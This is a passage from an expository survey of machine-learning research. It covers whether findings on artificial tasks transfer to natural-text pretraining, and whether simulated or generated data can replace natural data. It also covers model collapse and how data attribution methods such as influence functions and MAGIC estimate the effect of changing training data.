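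They recommended rewriting important documents in several ways before pretraining. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) cites Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset as an application of this idea, since it includes pages rephrased by a language model. Nvidia reported that models with 8 billion weights scored 3 points higher when trained on Nemotron-CC than on DCLM-Baseline, and 7 points higher than on FineWeb-Edu. This agrees with the finding about biographies but doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the datasets also differ in their filters.

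### What changes when web text is added

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), another part of the series, used similar biographies to measure how much a model can store. When models train only on these biographies, the number of facts they store grows in proportion to their size. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this proportional growth holds when the biographies are mixed with web text.

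Models with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25% or less of the training data, and learned steadily more only above 30%. Models with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, got almost none of the facts right at a share of 30% and 80% of them right at 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. The thresholds also appeared in the loss, so they did not come from scoring answers as either right or wrong.

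Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited capacity. A simplified version of the argument is as follows. Let *r* be the share of biographies and *M* the amount of information the model can store. Storing one more bit about the people lowers the average loss by *rc*, where *c* is smaller when the biographies cover more people. If the loss on web text falls toward its floor as *M*^(−α), using that bit for web text instead lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to (1 − *r*)*M*^(−α−1). The biographies are worth learning only when the first gain is larger, so the critical share satisfies

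*r* / (1 − *r*) ∝ *M*^(−(α+1)).

If α were 0.3, a hypothetical value, doubling the capacity would lower a critical share of 30% to about 15%. For the same reason, a small proxy model may learn nothing from a source that would be useful to a large one.

The argument implies that discarding some of the biographies can increase the number the model learns, because each remaining one appears more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this for biographies of invented people and for real biographies from Wikipedia. They also found the predicted power law in a set of facts from Wikipedia. The proportional rule from the purely artificial data therefore did not transfer, but a theory that accounted for the competing web text did better.

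Natural facts also differ from the invented ones in how often they appear. A growing model would probably reach the threshold for well-known facts before the one for obscure facts, so its total knowledge could grow smoothly even if it learned each group abruptly.

### Ranking designs on small tasks

Researchers also use artificial tasks to choose between network designs before training large models. One skill they test is associative recall, the ability to find something that appeared earlier in the text, as an induction head does when it completes a repeated name.

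An early artificial version of this test was misleading. Gated convolutions, an alternative to attention that needs less computation, solved it perfectly. But when *Zoology* (2023) compared models trained on the Pile, those with gated convolutions predicted text worse than those with attention, and associative recall accounted for 82% of the gap on average. To measure this, the researchers had to separate out the tokens that seemed to require recall. *Just read twice* (2024) describes one way to do this, which is to select words that complete a pair seen earlier in the passage but rare in the training data. The work on *Zoology* also led to a harder artificial test, in which a model has to answer several recall questions about the same sequence.

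Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, included this harder test in a set of six tasks:

- recalling which token was paired with another
- recalling pairs whose members are several tokens long
- recalling pairs scattered among irrelevant tokens
- copying selected tokens in order
- compressing a sequence into one token and reconstructing it
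- memorizing a fixed list of pairs

Researchers trained 21 designs with only two blocks of layers each, which took minutes per task. Designs that alternated different kinds of layers scored 8.1% higher on average than the others. They then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on the Pile. Among successive versions of a design called Hyena, those with better average scores on the small tasks had lower perplexity on natural text at every compute budget. The new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing ones for the same amount of computation.

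Poli and colleagues found a noisier relationship between scores on the small tasks and perplexity when they compared different families of designs. Scores on the memorization task had no detectable relationship with perplexity, possibly because the designs all did about equally well on it. The designs also ranked differently on natural text when the researchers split the text into single bytes instead of the usual longer tokens. The standard transformer then did worse than the alternatives, including some without attention. One set of scores on artificial tasks can't match both rankings, so to predict a ranking, a researcher also has to know how the text will be split.

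*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies select, formulate and score artificial tasks differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A researcher who can choose among many tasks may also find one that ranks model designs correctly by chance.

### Predictions tested on a trillion tokens of text

The largest test of transfer concerns a set of tasks from *Physics of Language Models* (2025). On these tasks, models with fewer than 100 million weights had performed better with Canon layers, which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. The tasks had also revealed weaknesses in linear models, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token.

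Allen-Zhu tested these findings by training 64 models on one or two trillion tokens of web text. A run on the artificial tasks takes about 10 to 128 hours on one chip. A run on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000 chip-hours for a model with 1.3 billion weights and about 40,000 for one with 8 billion.

| Finding on artificial tasks | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens of text | 1.3 to 8 billion weights, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
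|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more elaborate one | Differences within the noise | Average scores within 0.3 points |
| Linear models are poor at finding facts in the prompt | Gap visible but less convincing | Clear gap |
| Linear models are slower to learn lookups that take several steps | All models fail | Nearly all models guess |

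The improved transformers scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher on average across 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion weights, they needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final MMLU score. Results on the artificial tasks had correctly predicted an improvement, but not the 28% figure.

To test lookup, Allen-Zhu gave models a prompt with five people's birth years mixed into 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, then asked for one of the years. Transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, while linear models were right about 72% to 98% of the time. Standard benchmarks had not revealed this weakness, because the linear models matched or beat transformers on them.

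These results are strong evidence that some rankings transfer, though the researcher was testing his own framework. In one clear exception, adding Canon layers to a linear model with 1.3 billion weights lowered its MMLU score by 2 to 3 points. The improved transformers also used a modified encoding of token positions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of that change and the Canon layers.

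The question about multi-step lookups remains open. In the simplest version, three sentences each give a person's birth year, three more each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the model has to give the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

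Allen-Zhu concludes that artificial tasks reveal differences between designs that natural-text runs can miss. For Canon layers this is persuasive, because larger runs showed a gain that smaller runs had missed. For lookups with several steps, nobody has yet done a natural-text run that could test the prediction. If we blamed every missing effect on a run that was too small, no result could count against the artificial tasks.

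### Grokking in language models

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered that a network can begin to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, an effect named after their paper, *Grokking*. In their setup, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces, a small transformer learns addition modulo 97. The network trains on a random half of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. It first learns to answer those sums but not the others. After much more training on the same sums, its accuracy on the others rises sharply.

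Pretraining on natural text differs in two ways that make this exact pattern unlikely. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that an arithmetic dataset contains every possible case and follows an exact rule. Language models also usually train on most of their text about once, whereas a network that groks trains on the same examples thousands of times. A researcher could deduce from the number of passes alone that a language model has no long period of training on text it has already learned, but not whether some weaker kind of delay would still occur.

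Li, Fan and Zhou (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025) looked for a delay between memorization and generalization in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, using ten saved checkpoints. They counted a passage as memorized once its loss fell and stayed low, and measured generalization by benchmark scores after light fine-tuning. They found no single moment when the model as a whole began to generalize. When they matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the passages had settled. The delay was longer for groups that the model had memorized later.

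However, the researchers had grouped the questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, so a sharp rise in each group was expected. The delays are better evidence, but a low loss on a passage the model has read only once can also result from generalization. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used a different measure, based on when the model had been exposed to the key phrases in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They found delayed generalization for all five grammatical phenomena they studied.

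Language models therefore seem to show local delays instead of one dramatic change, and part of the resemblance to grokking on artificial tasks comes from a broader definition of grokking. Grokking isn't guaranteed on artificial data either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that an arithmetic model was about 98% accurate on familiar kinds of sums but still got a held-out combination wrong every time after 1.5 million training steps.

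### Effects that transfer for other reasons

A finding can transfer to natural text even if the original explanation for it was wrong. Several teams have trained models on artificial sequences before natural text, and earlier work credited the benefit to a kind of grammar that the sequences teach. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit persisted in models with up to 7 billion weights, but wasn't consistently accompanied by better judgments of grammar. It suggests designing the sequences to teach retrieval over long distances instead. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that the benefit disappeared by the time models had trained on a billion tokens of natural text, even when the artificial stage received extra computation.

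Artificial data can also reveal a weakness that an average score on natural tasks hides. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), putting a page's web address before its text can speed up pretraining by as much as 33%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the same idea with invented grammars, where the researchers controlled the hidden categories behind each text. Labels made models worse at inferring those categories from short passages. In natural pretraining, *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels helped when placed before the text, while broad ones made no noticeable difference.

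### Predicting and checking transfer

Sometimes a researcher can judge in advance whether a finding is likely to transfer. For instance, she can count how often natural text repeats rare word pairs and, if such repeats are common, expect designs that are poor at recall to perform worse. She can also check whether her artificial data leaves out competing material or repeats each example far more often than natural training does. But these checks cover only differences she has thought of. The researchers who built the early recall test knew that recall mattered and still made the test too easy, which became clear only when others compared models trained on natural text.

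Researchers can test several findings on natural text in a single pretraining run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) conducted ten experiments in one such run, altering 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. They reproduced the main results of five earlier studies and, when they tested for interference between the experiments, found little.

One of the ten directly addressed transfer from artificial data. Earlier researchers had trained small models entirely on computer-generated arithmetic word problems and found that the models could solve problems with more steps than any in their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced only 0.09% of their natural data with such problems. Their model with 1.5 billion weights got much better at these problems and somewhat better at ones with more steps than those in training. The effect was small, but it still appeared when the model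 had many other things to learn.

A negative result from this kind of check would be harder to interpret because an effect that seems to disappear in a small run could still return in a larger one, given the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found.

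## Can simulated or generated data stand in for natural data?

Researchers use artificial data both to study how networks learn and to train models that will work on natural data. The statistics of artificial data can come from a designer's formula, from a simulator that imitates how the world produces data, or from a model already trained on natural data. If data from formulas or simulators could fully replace natural data, someone could write down the facts a network needs without sampling the world.

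### Fractals and structured noise

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, taught a network to recognize fractals before it saw any photographs. To make a fractal, their program generates two to eight random rules, each of which stretches, rotates and shifts a point. It then moves a point repeatedly, picking one of the rules at random each time, and draws a dot wherever the point lands. The dots form a shape that may look like a leaf. Each set of rules defines a class, and small changes to the numbers in the rules give different images of that class, so nobody has to label the images.

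After the network had learned to distinguish 10,000 classes of fractals, the researchers fine-tuned it on natural images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | No pretraining | Pretraining on fractals | Pretraining on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 62.7% | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | 58.9% | 73.6% | 85.8% |
| Places-365, scenes | 49.9% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
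| Omniglot, handwritten characters | 1.1% | 29.2% | 17.5% |

Pretraining on fractals helped a lot on the smaller datasets, but pretraining on photographs helped more with animals and everyday objects, which ImageNet also contains. On ImageNet, the network scored 71.5% with fractal pretraining, lower than the 76.1% it scored without it.

Much of the success also came from fine-tuning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.4% when fine-tuning could change only the final layer and 93.4% when it could change every layer. Freezing the first two of the five groups of layers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Apparently, the early layers had learned features from fractals that also worked for photographs, while the later layers had to be trained on photographs.

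Formulas can also copy statistics that researchers have measured in photographs. If we split a photograph into wave patterns, the strength of a pattern with *f* waves across the picture falls roughly as

1/*f*^α,

with α close to 1. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, generated random images with this property and with roughly natural colors and local contrasts. They pretrained networks on these images, froze them, and used photographs only to train a final layer that sorted ImageNet into its 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 23.9% for fractals and 40.1% for a mixture of four kinds of artificial image. An untrained network reached 4.4%, and one pretrained on ImageNet photographs reached 67.5%. The mixture therefore gave a little over half of the improvement that photographs gave.

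These formulas still depended on observation, since researchers had measured α in photographs decades earlier. Kataoka and colleagues also chose the settings of their fractals by testing on photographs. For example, drawing each dot as a 3 × 3 pixel patch instead of a single pixel raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.1% to 72.0%.

Artificial images don't need to look realistic to be useful for training. Baradad and colleagues found that images from some simulators looked natural but varied too little to train good networks. *Shaping Useful Noise* (Choi, Torralba and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the balance between realism and variety, using a model trained on ImageNet to estimate how probable each image is. Real photographs range from simple scenes with high probability to dense textures with low probability, and the researchers measured how closely each artificial dataset matched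 that range. Across nine datasets, a larger mismatch went with lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.87). The correlation was much weaker in a second test with 14 simpler datasets, at −0.26 and −0.15 on two sets of difficult images. Developers could use this measure to screen image-generating formulas before training, but computing it requires a model of natural images.

Images generated from formulas may lack information about which parts belong to the same object. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) describes networks that are trained only on artificial images and look up real images in a separate memory. When dividing photographs into objects, they performed within 10% of networks trained on real data. The gap arose because they represented parts of the same object too differently. A network needs some information about cars to treat a wheel and a windshield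 as parts of one object.

### Brackets and cellular automata before text

For text, the formulas produce strings of symbols that a model learns to predict before it trains on natural language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets such as "([{])}", where every opening bracket has a matching closing one but pairs may cross. They reasoned that the strings should have nested dependencies, as sentences do, and follow a pattern that transformers can learn reliably at any length. A model with a billion weights that started with these strings reached the same loss on natural text as one that didn't, with 33% fewer tokens overall. In smaller experiments, models did worse if they started with random strings or trained too long on brackets.

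In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of generated grids before the main training. Each grid has 12 × 12 cells, each holding one of ten values. A small network with random weights repeatedly updates every cell from its own value and those of its neighbors. Each sequence uses a new random network, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier grids. Starting with 164 million tokens of these grids lowered perplexity on natural text by up to 6% and worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text. The gain on GSM8K word problems was small, from 36.6% to 37.9% solved within 32 attempts.

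Stern and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments and found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then gave the token embeddings smaller random starting values. This improved the model trained only on text by 9.0%, and the advantage of training on cellular automata disappeared. That training may therefore have made up for poor starting values instead of teaching the model something that text could not.

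They also compared brackets, automata and two other starting datasets with natural text at equal total computation. None gave a lower loss than training only on natural text, even when only 100 million different tokens of text were available and the model had to train on them repeatedly. Models quickly got worse at predicting the artificial strings once training on text began. Mixing the strings in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the loss on text.

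The artificial stage did help when it received extra computation and the model had only 50 to 100 million tokens of natural text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from. Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million weights, so the gains that Lee and colleagues had reported at 3 billion remain unexplained.

### A network trained on invented tables

TabPFN is the strongest case for simulation. It is a transformer that predicts missing entries in one column of a table, such as whether each patient has a disease, from the other columns. It is trained only once, on generated tables, whereas most methods train a new model for each table. It then takes a real table as its prompt and predicts the missing entries by in-context learning.

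Each training table comes from a random structural causal model, a set of equations that computes every variable from its causes and some noise. For instance, a program might generate

*x*₁ = noise

*x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + noise

*y* = 1 if *x*₁ − *x*₂ + noise > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The program that generates TabPFN's training tables chooses new causes and equations for each one. During training, TabPFN is given some complete rows from a table and has to predict *y* for the others. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million such tables.

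The best predictions for this training task follow from Bayes' rule:

*P*(*y* | new row, table) = Σ *P*(*y* | new row, rule) × *P*(rule | table),

where the sum covers every rule that the program might have used. Suppose there are only two rules, which give the new patient a 90% and a 20% chance of disease. If the known rows make the first rule three times as probable as the second, the prediction is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%. TabPFN learns to approximate this average.

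Simulated data can stand in for natural data on many real tables, though not on all. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a method that fits many small decision trees to each table, on several medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart disease dataset, but these differences are smaller than the variation in the scores. It clearly did worse than XGBoost on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

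Early versions of TabPFN could handle only small tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives limits of 1,000 rows for the first version, 10,000 for the second and 50,000 for version 2.5. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest release, version 3.5. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabFM, a similar model trained on hundreds of millions of generated tables.

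But TabPFN still relies on natural data in two ways. Its designers wrote the program to imitate features of real tables, such as uneven noise and a mix of numbers and categories. And when someone uses TabPFN, the facts about diabetes come from the patients' rows in the prompt. The network learns from the generated tables which kinds of relationship to expect and how to weigh the evidence for them.

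Training on real tables can improve those expectations. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training TabPFN's second version on real data and got better predictions on 29 small datasets. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's estimates of its own uncertainty also depend on the designers' choice of generating program. If a real table follows a kind of rule that the program almost never produces, TabPFN could make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

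### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Language model developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC and that several recent models used hundreds of billions of generated tokens in pretraining.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports experiments on about 600 models with up to 3 billion weights, each trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights rephrased web pages as polished text or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook-style text on subjects taken from web pages. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. But with a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models with large data budgets reached the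 same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and the amount of data, but settled at around 30%. Models trained only on textbook-style text had notably higher loss on many kinds of natural text.

Rephrasing training text can help a model even if it adds no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found that a model may fail to answer questions about a fact that appeared in its training data in only one wording. A generator can supply more wordings, but its information about the world comes from the text it was trained on and the pages it is given to rephrase. It can also work out consequences of that information, such as the solutions to new sums, which a program can check, but it can't deduce the results of an election held after the text was written.

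### How rare items disappear

Relying on generated data becomes risky when each model learns from the output of the one before, because the models can get worse, a problem called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data distribution.

Suppose a list contains 10,000 names, and "Isolde" appears once. A generator that copies the frequencies perfectly draws 10,000 names to make a new list. The chance that it never draws "Isolde" is

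(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If the next generator learns only from the new list, a name that has vanished can't come back.

| Number of new lists | Chance that a name with 1 original copy survives | Chance that a name with 10 original copies survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 27% | 96% |
| 10 | 16% | 82% |

A neural network can produce names it has never seen, so it won't necessarily lose names in exactly this way. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides the limited sample: the network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best weights.

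*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers normally add new data to old data instead of replacing it. Keeping the original list guarantees that "Isolde" never disappears. It also limits the random errors in common statistics, such as the share of names that end in "a". Suppose each list's sampling error has variance *v*. If each list replaces the last, the total variance after *k* lists is *kv*. If they accumulate, the *k*th list makes up only 1/*k* of the data, and the total is

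*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds 1.65*v*. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proves that the error has a finite limit in a simplified setting, and reports that accumulation also prevented collapse in experiments with several model sizes and designs.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions an opposing argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and that developers may need fresh natural data each time. Errors that are always in the same direction could have this effect. If every generator exaggerates the share by *b*, the error after 100 lists is 99*b* with replacement and about 4.2*b* with accumulation. The error with accumulation keeps growing because natural data makes up less and less of the total. If half of each training set is the original data and half is the newest generated list, the error never exceeds *b*. This agrees with a result cited in *Reviewing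 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

### Which tasks can do without sampling

Whether simulation removes the need for sampling depends on how much of the task somebody can already write down.

| Task | What artificial data can supply | What natural data still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Every correct answer | Nothing |
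| Judging depth or motion in images | Scenes with exact labels, from a program that renders them | Enough knowledge of real scenes to make the simulated ones varied and relevant |
| Recognizing objects | Features for the early layers | Which parts form an object, and its name |
| Predicting from small tables | Expectations about common kinds of relationship | The rows of the table in question |
| Answering factual questions | More wordings of each fact | The facts |

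The success of fractals and invented tables suggests that some useful structure is generic. The no-free-lunch theorems require a learner to have some suitable bias, and a short program can apparently supply part of that bias. It's unclear how much of that program a designer could have written without experience of the world, because researchers chose the formulas that worked on natural data. The case is weaker for language, because the benefit of generic structure mostly disappears once a model has plenty of text.

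Generated data also doesn't remove the need to train a network. It can weaken the claim that a researcher must sample the world, but the fourth premise concerns facts that show up only in training, and researchers used training runs to find out what worked for all these methods. TabPFN offers a partial way around this, because anyone with the program that generates its tables can write down the predictions the network should approximate, which nobody can do for a language model trained on web text. But calculating those predictions directly is usually too slow, so the developers trained a network to approximate them.

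## Can the effect of changing the training data be calculated without retraining?

A developer may want to know how a trained model would have turned out with different data, such as whether it would still make a certain mistake if she had left out some group of web pages. She can find out by removing those pages and training again. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate the answer without retraining.

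The quantity she wants is a data counterfactual. Let *f*(*D*) be some measurement of the model trained on dataset *D*, such as its loss on one test question. The effect of removing a set of examples *S* is then

*f*(*D* without *S*) − *f*(*D*),

with the design and all other settings unchanged.

### Influence functions

Statisticians developed a shortcut for simple models in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to machine learning in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that removing one of *n* examples changes the trained weights by about

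(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ *g*,

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and *H* is the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing one upsets this balance by *g*/*n*, and multiplying by *H*⁻¹ gives the distance the weights must move to restore it.

Suppose someone predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single weight, the price per kilometer. She fits the weight to ten rides by minimizing the average of half the squared error. The squared distances add up to 100, and the best price is $2 per kilometer. Three of the rides were 3 kilometers long and cost $8 each, although the model predicts $6. For one of these rides,

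*g* = 3 × (6 − 8) = −6

*H* = 100/10 = 10

change in price = (1/10) × (1/10) × (−6) = −0.06.

| Number of $8 rides removed | Price per km predicted by the formula | Price per km after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.940 | $1.934 |
| 2 | $1.880 | $1.854 |
| 3 | $1.820 | $1.753 |

The formula is nearly right for removing one ride but captures only 73% of the change from removing three. It adds up the separate effects, but each removal leaves less data to determine the price, so the next removal changes it more. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that adding scores ignores all interactions between examples. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, but removing both may make the model forget it.

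### Why the formula fails for deep networks

The first obstacle is that inverting *H* takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights. For talkie's 13 billion weights, that is about 2 × 10³⁰ operations, or about 100 million times as many as its training run took. Researchers therefore use approximations, but the approximations are not the main source of error.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining and traced most of the mismatch to three causes.

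- **Many low points.** The formula assumes a convex loss, which has a single lowest point, like a bowl. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training again from random weights can end at a different one.
- **Incomplete training.** Developers usually stop before the gradients cancel out. Part of the difference after retraining then comes from further training rather than from the missing example.
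- **Damping.** *H* often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a term that makes it invertible. This has the side effect of penalizing movement away from the trained weights.

For most of the networks Bae and colleagues studied, the remaining errors, including those from approximating *H*⁻¹, were at least ten times smaller. They concluded that the formula is instead a good estimate of how the model would change if it lost one training example but had to keep its predictions close to the current ones. That estimate can still help to find mislabeled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) aims to estimate the same quantity for language models.

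An example's effect on a network also depends on when it appears in training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common attribution methods give inconsistent scores when researchers shuffle the training data. In one case, an example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later.

### Fitting a formula to many training runs

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining instead of assumptions about the loss. Researchers train many models on random subsets of a dataset and record each model's loss on one test example. They then fit a formula that predicts this loss. In the linear version that Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) describe in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, each training example has a fixed number τ, and

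predicted loss = the sum of τ over all examples in the subset.

This resembles the regressions that predict the best data mixture, but it has a number for every example instead of every source. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the formula has 50,000 unknowns, and finding them without further assumptions takes at least 50,000 trained models. Fewer models are needed if we assume that most images have no effect on a given test example, but training many copies of a large language model would still be far too expensive.

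Later methods estimate τ from just a few trained models. To test them, researchers remove random groups of examples, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. Khaddaj and colleagues got a correlation of at most 0.21 on ImageNet with TRAK, one of the leading methods. They attribute the low correlation partly to weaknesses in the methods and partly to chance differences between training runs.

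### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only a change in the data can change the result, as with *microgpt*'s fixed seed. It predicts how that change would have affected one particular model, whereas most earlier methods try to predict the average result over many seeds.

MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates through it. In the taxi example, suppose training starts at $2 per kilometer with one $8 ride removed. Let δ be the change in price so far, compared with keeping the ride, and let η be the learning rate. After each step of gradient descent,

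new δ = (1 − η*H*) × old δ + η*g*/*n*.

With η = 0.05, δ is −0.03 after one step, −0.045 after two and −0.0525 after three, and it approaches −0.06, the value given by the influence function. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence functions are the limit of this kind of calculation more generally, even without a convex loss. Calculating step by step has the advantage of also working for a run that stops early.

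Working forward like this would require a separate calculation for every training example. MAGIC instead works backward from the final measurement. At each step, it calculates how much each example used there affected the result, then moves to the step before. This gives the scores of all the training examples in one pass, but it requires the network's weights at every step, in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much memory. According to *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to robot training, the program saves some of the intermediate models and recreates the others by repeating the updates in between.

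Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma-2B test covered only fine-tuning on about 300,000 instruction examples, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. MAGIC's predictions were also nearly perfect for fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they weren't designed to predict the behavior of a single model, but MAGIC's accuracy is remarkable for a network whose loss isn't convex.

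Each backward pass in MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and gives predictions for only one output. Retraining once gives the exact effect of one removal on every output. MAGIC is therefore worth using to compare many possible removals for a few outputs, but retraining takes less computation when there is only one removal to test.

The method also needs a smooth training process, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand are enough to make the rest of training smooth, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

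### Many predictions at once

Scoring 500 outputs with MAGIC takes 500 backward passes, which use as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce this computation by combining outputs. A backward pass for the sum of two losses gives the sum of their scores. If many outputs depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen combinations contain much of the information about all of them. The method pairs each backward pass with a forward pass to estimate how much each output has in common with the combination.

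They developed two ways of choosing the combinations. SPELL aims for accurate predictions for every output. These are its correlations for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data:

| Backward passes | Image network trained on CIFAR-10 | Language model fine-tuned on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL used 80% to 90% fewer backward passes than MAGIC but lost much of its accuracy, though it still did better than the practical alternatives. The other method, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the full table of scores. On CIFAR-10, 100 passes brought the table's overall error down to 16%, but the average correlation was only 0.34. Outputs with large scores dominate the overall error, so a table with a low overall error can still give poor predictions for the many outputs with small scores.

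### Different definitions of influence

Two attribution methods can disagree even if neither is wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that the influence of an example depends on three choices: which behavior to measure, what to do to the example, and how training proceeds afterward.

To separate these choices from approximation errors, they used a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could calculate the answers precisely. Ranking the training examples by their influence on the network's raw score for a class gave very different results from ranking them by their influence on the loss. This can happen because the loss depends on how the scores for different classes compare. A training picture that raises the scores for "shirt" and "coat" equally has a large influence on the shirt score but doesn't make the network favor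 one over the other. Removing an example also gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. The ranking after a single training step had almost no relationship to the influence function's ranking, which assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its new lowest point.

A developer therefore has to define the change she cares about before choosing a method. If she plans to retrain with a new seed, the average over seeds may be more useful than the history of one model. But the average can miss an example's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe examples that greatly change the spread of results between runs without necessarily changing the mean. In reinforcement learning, she also has to decide whether to let later data change. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that when a learner's behavior affects the data it receives, changing one example can change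 the examples that follow.

### How far from the original run do the predictions hold?

Influence functions and MAGIC start from a completed training run and estimate the results of training on slightly different data. A single backward pass gives a prediction for each of the enormous number of ways to remove 1% of the dataset. This weakens the disputed fourth premise for datasets close to one already used for training, but it doesn't help with forecasts made before any run.

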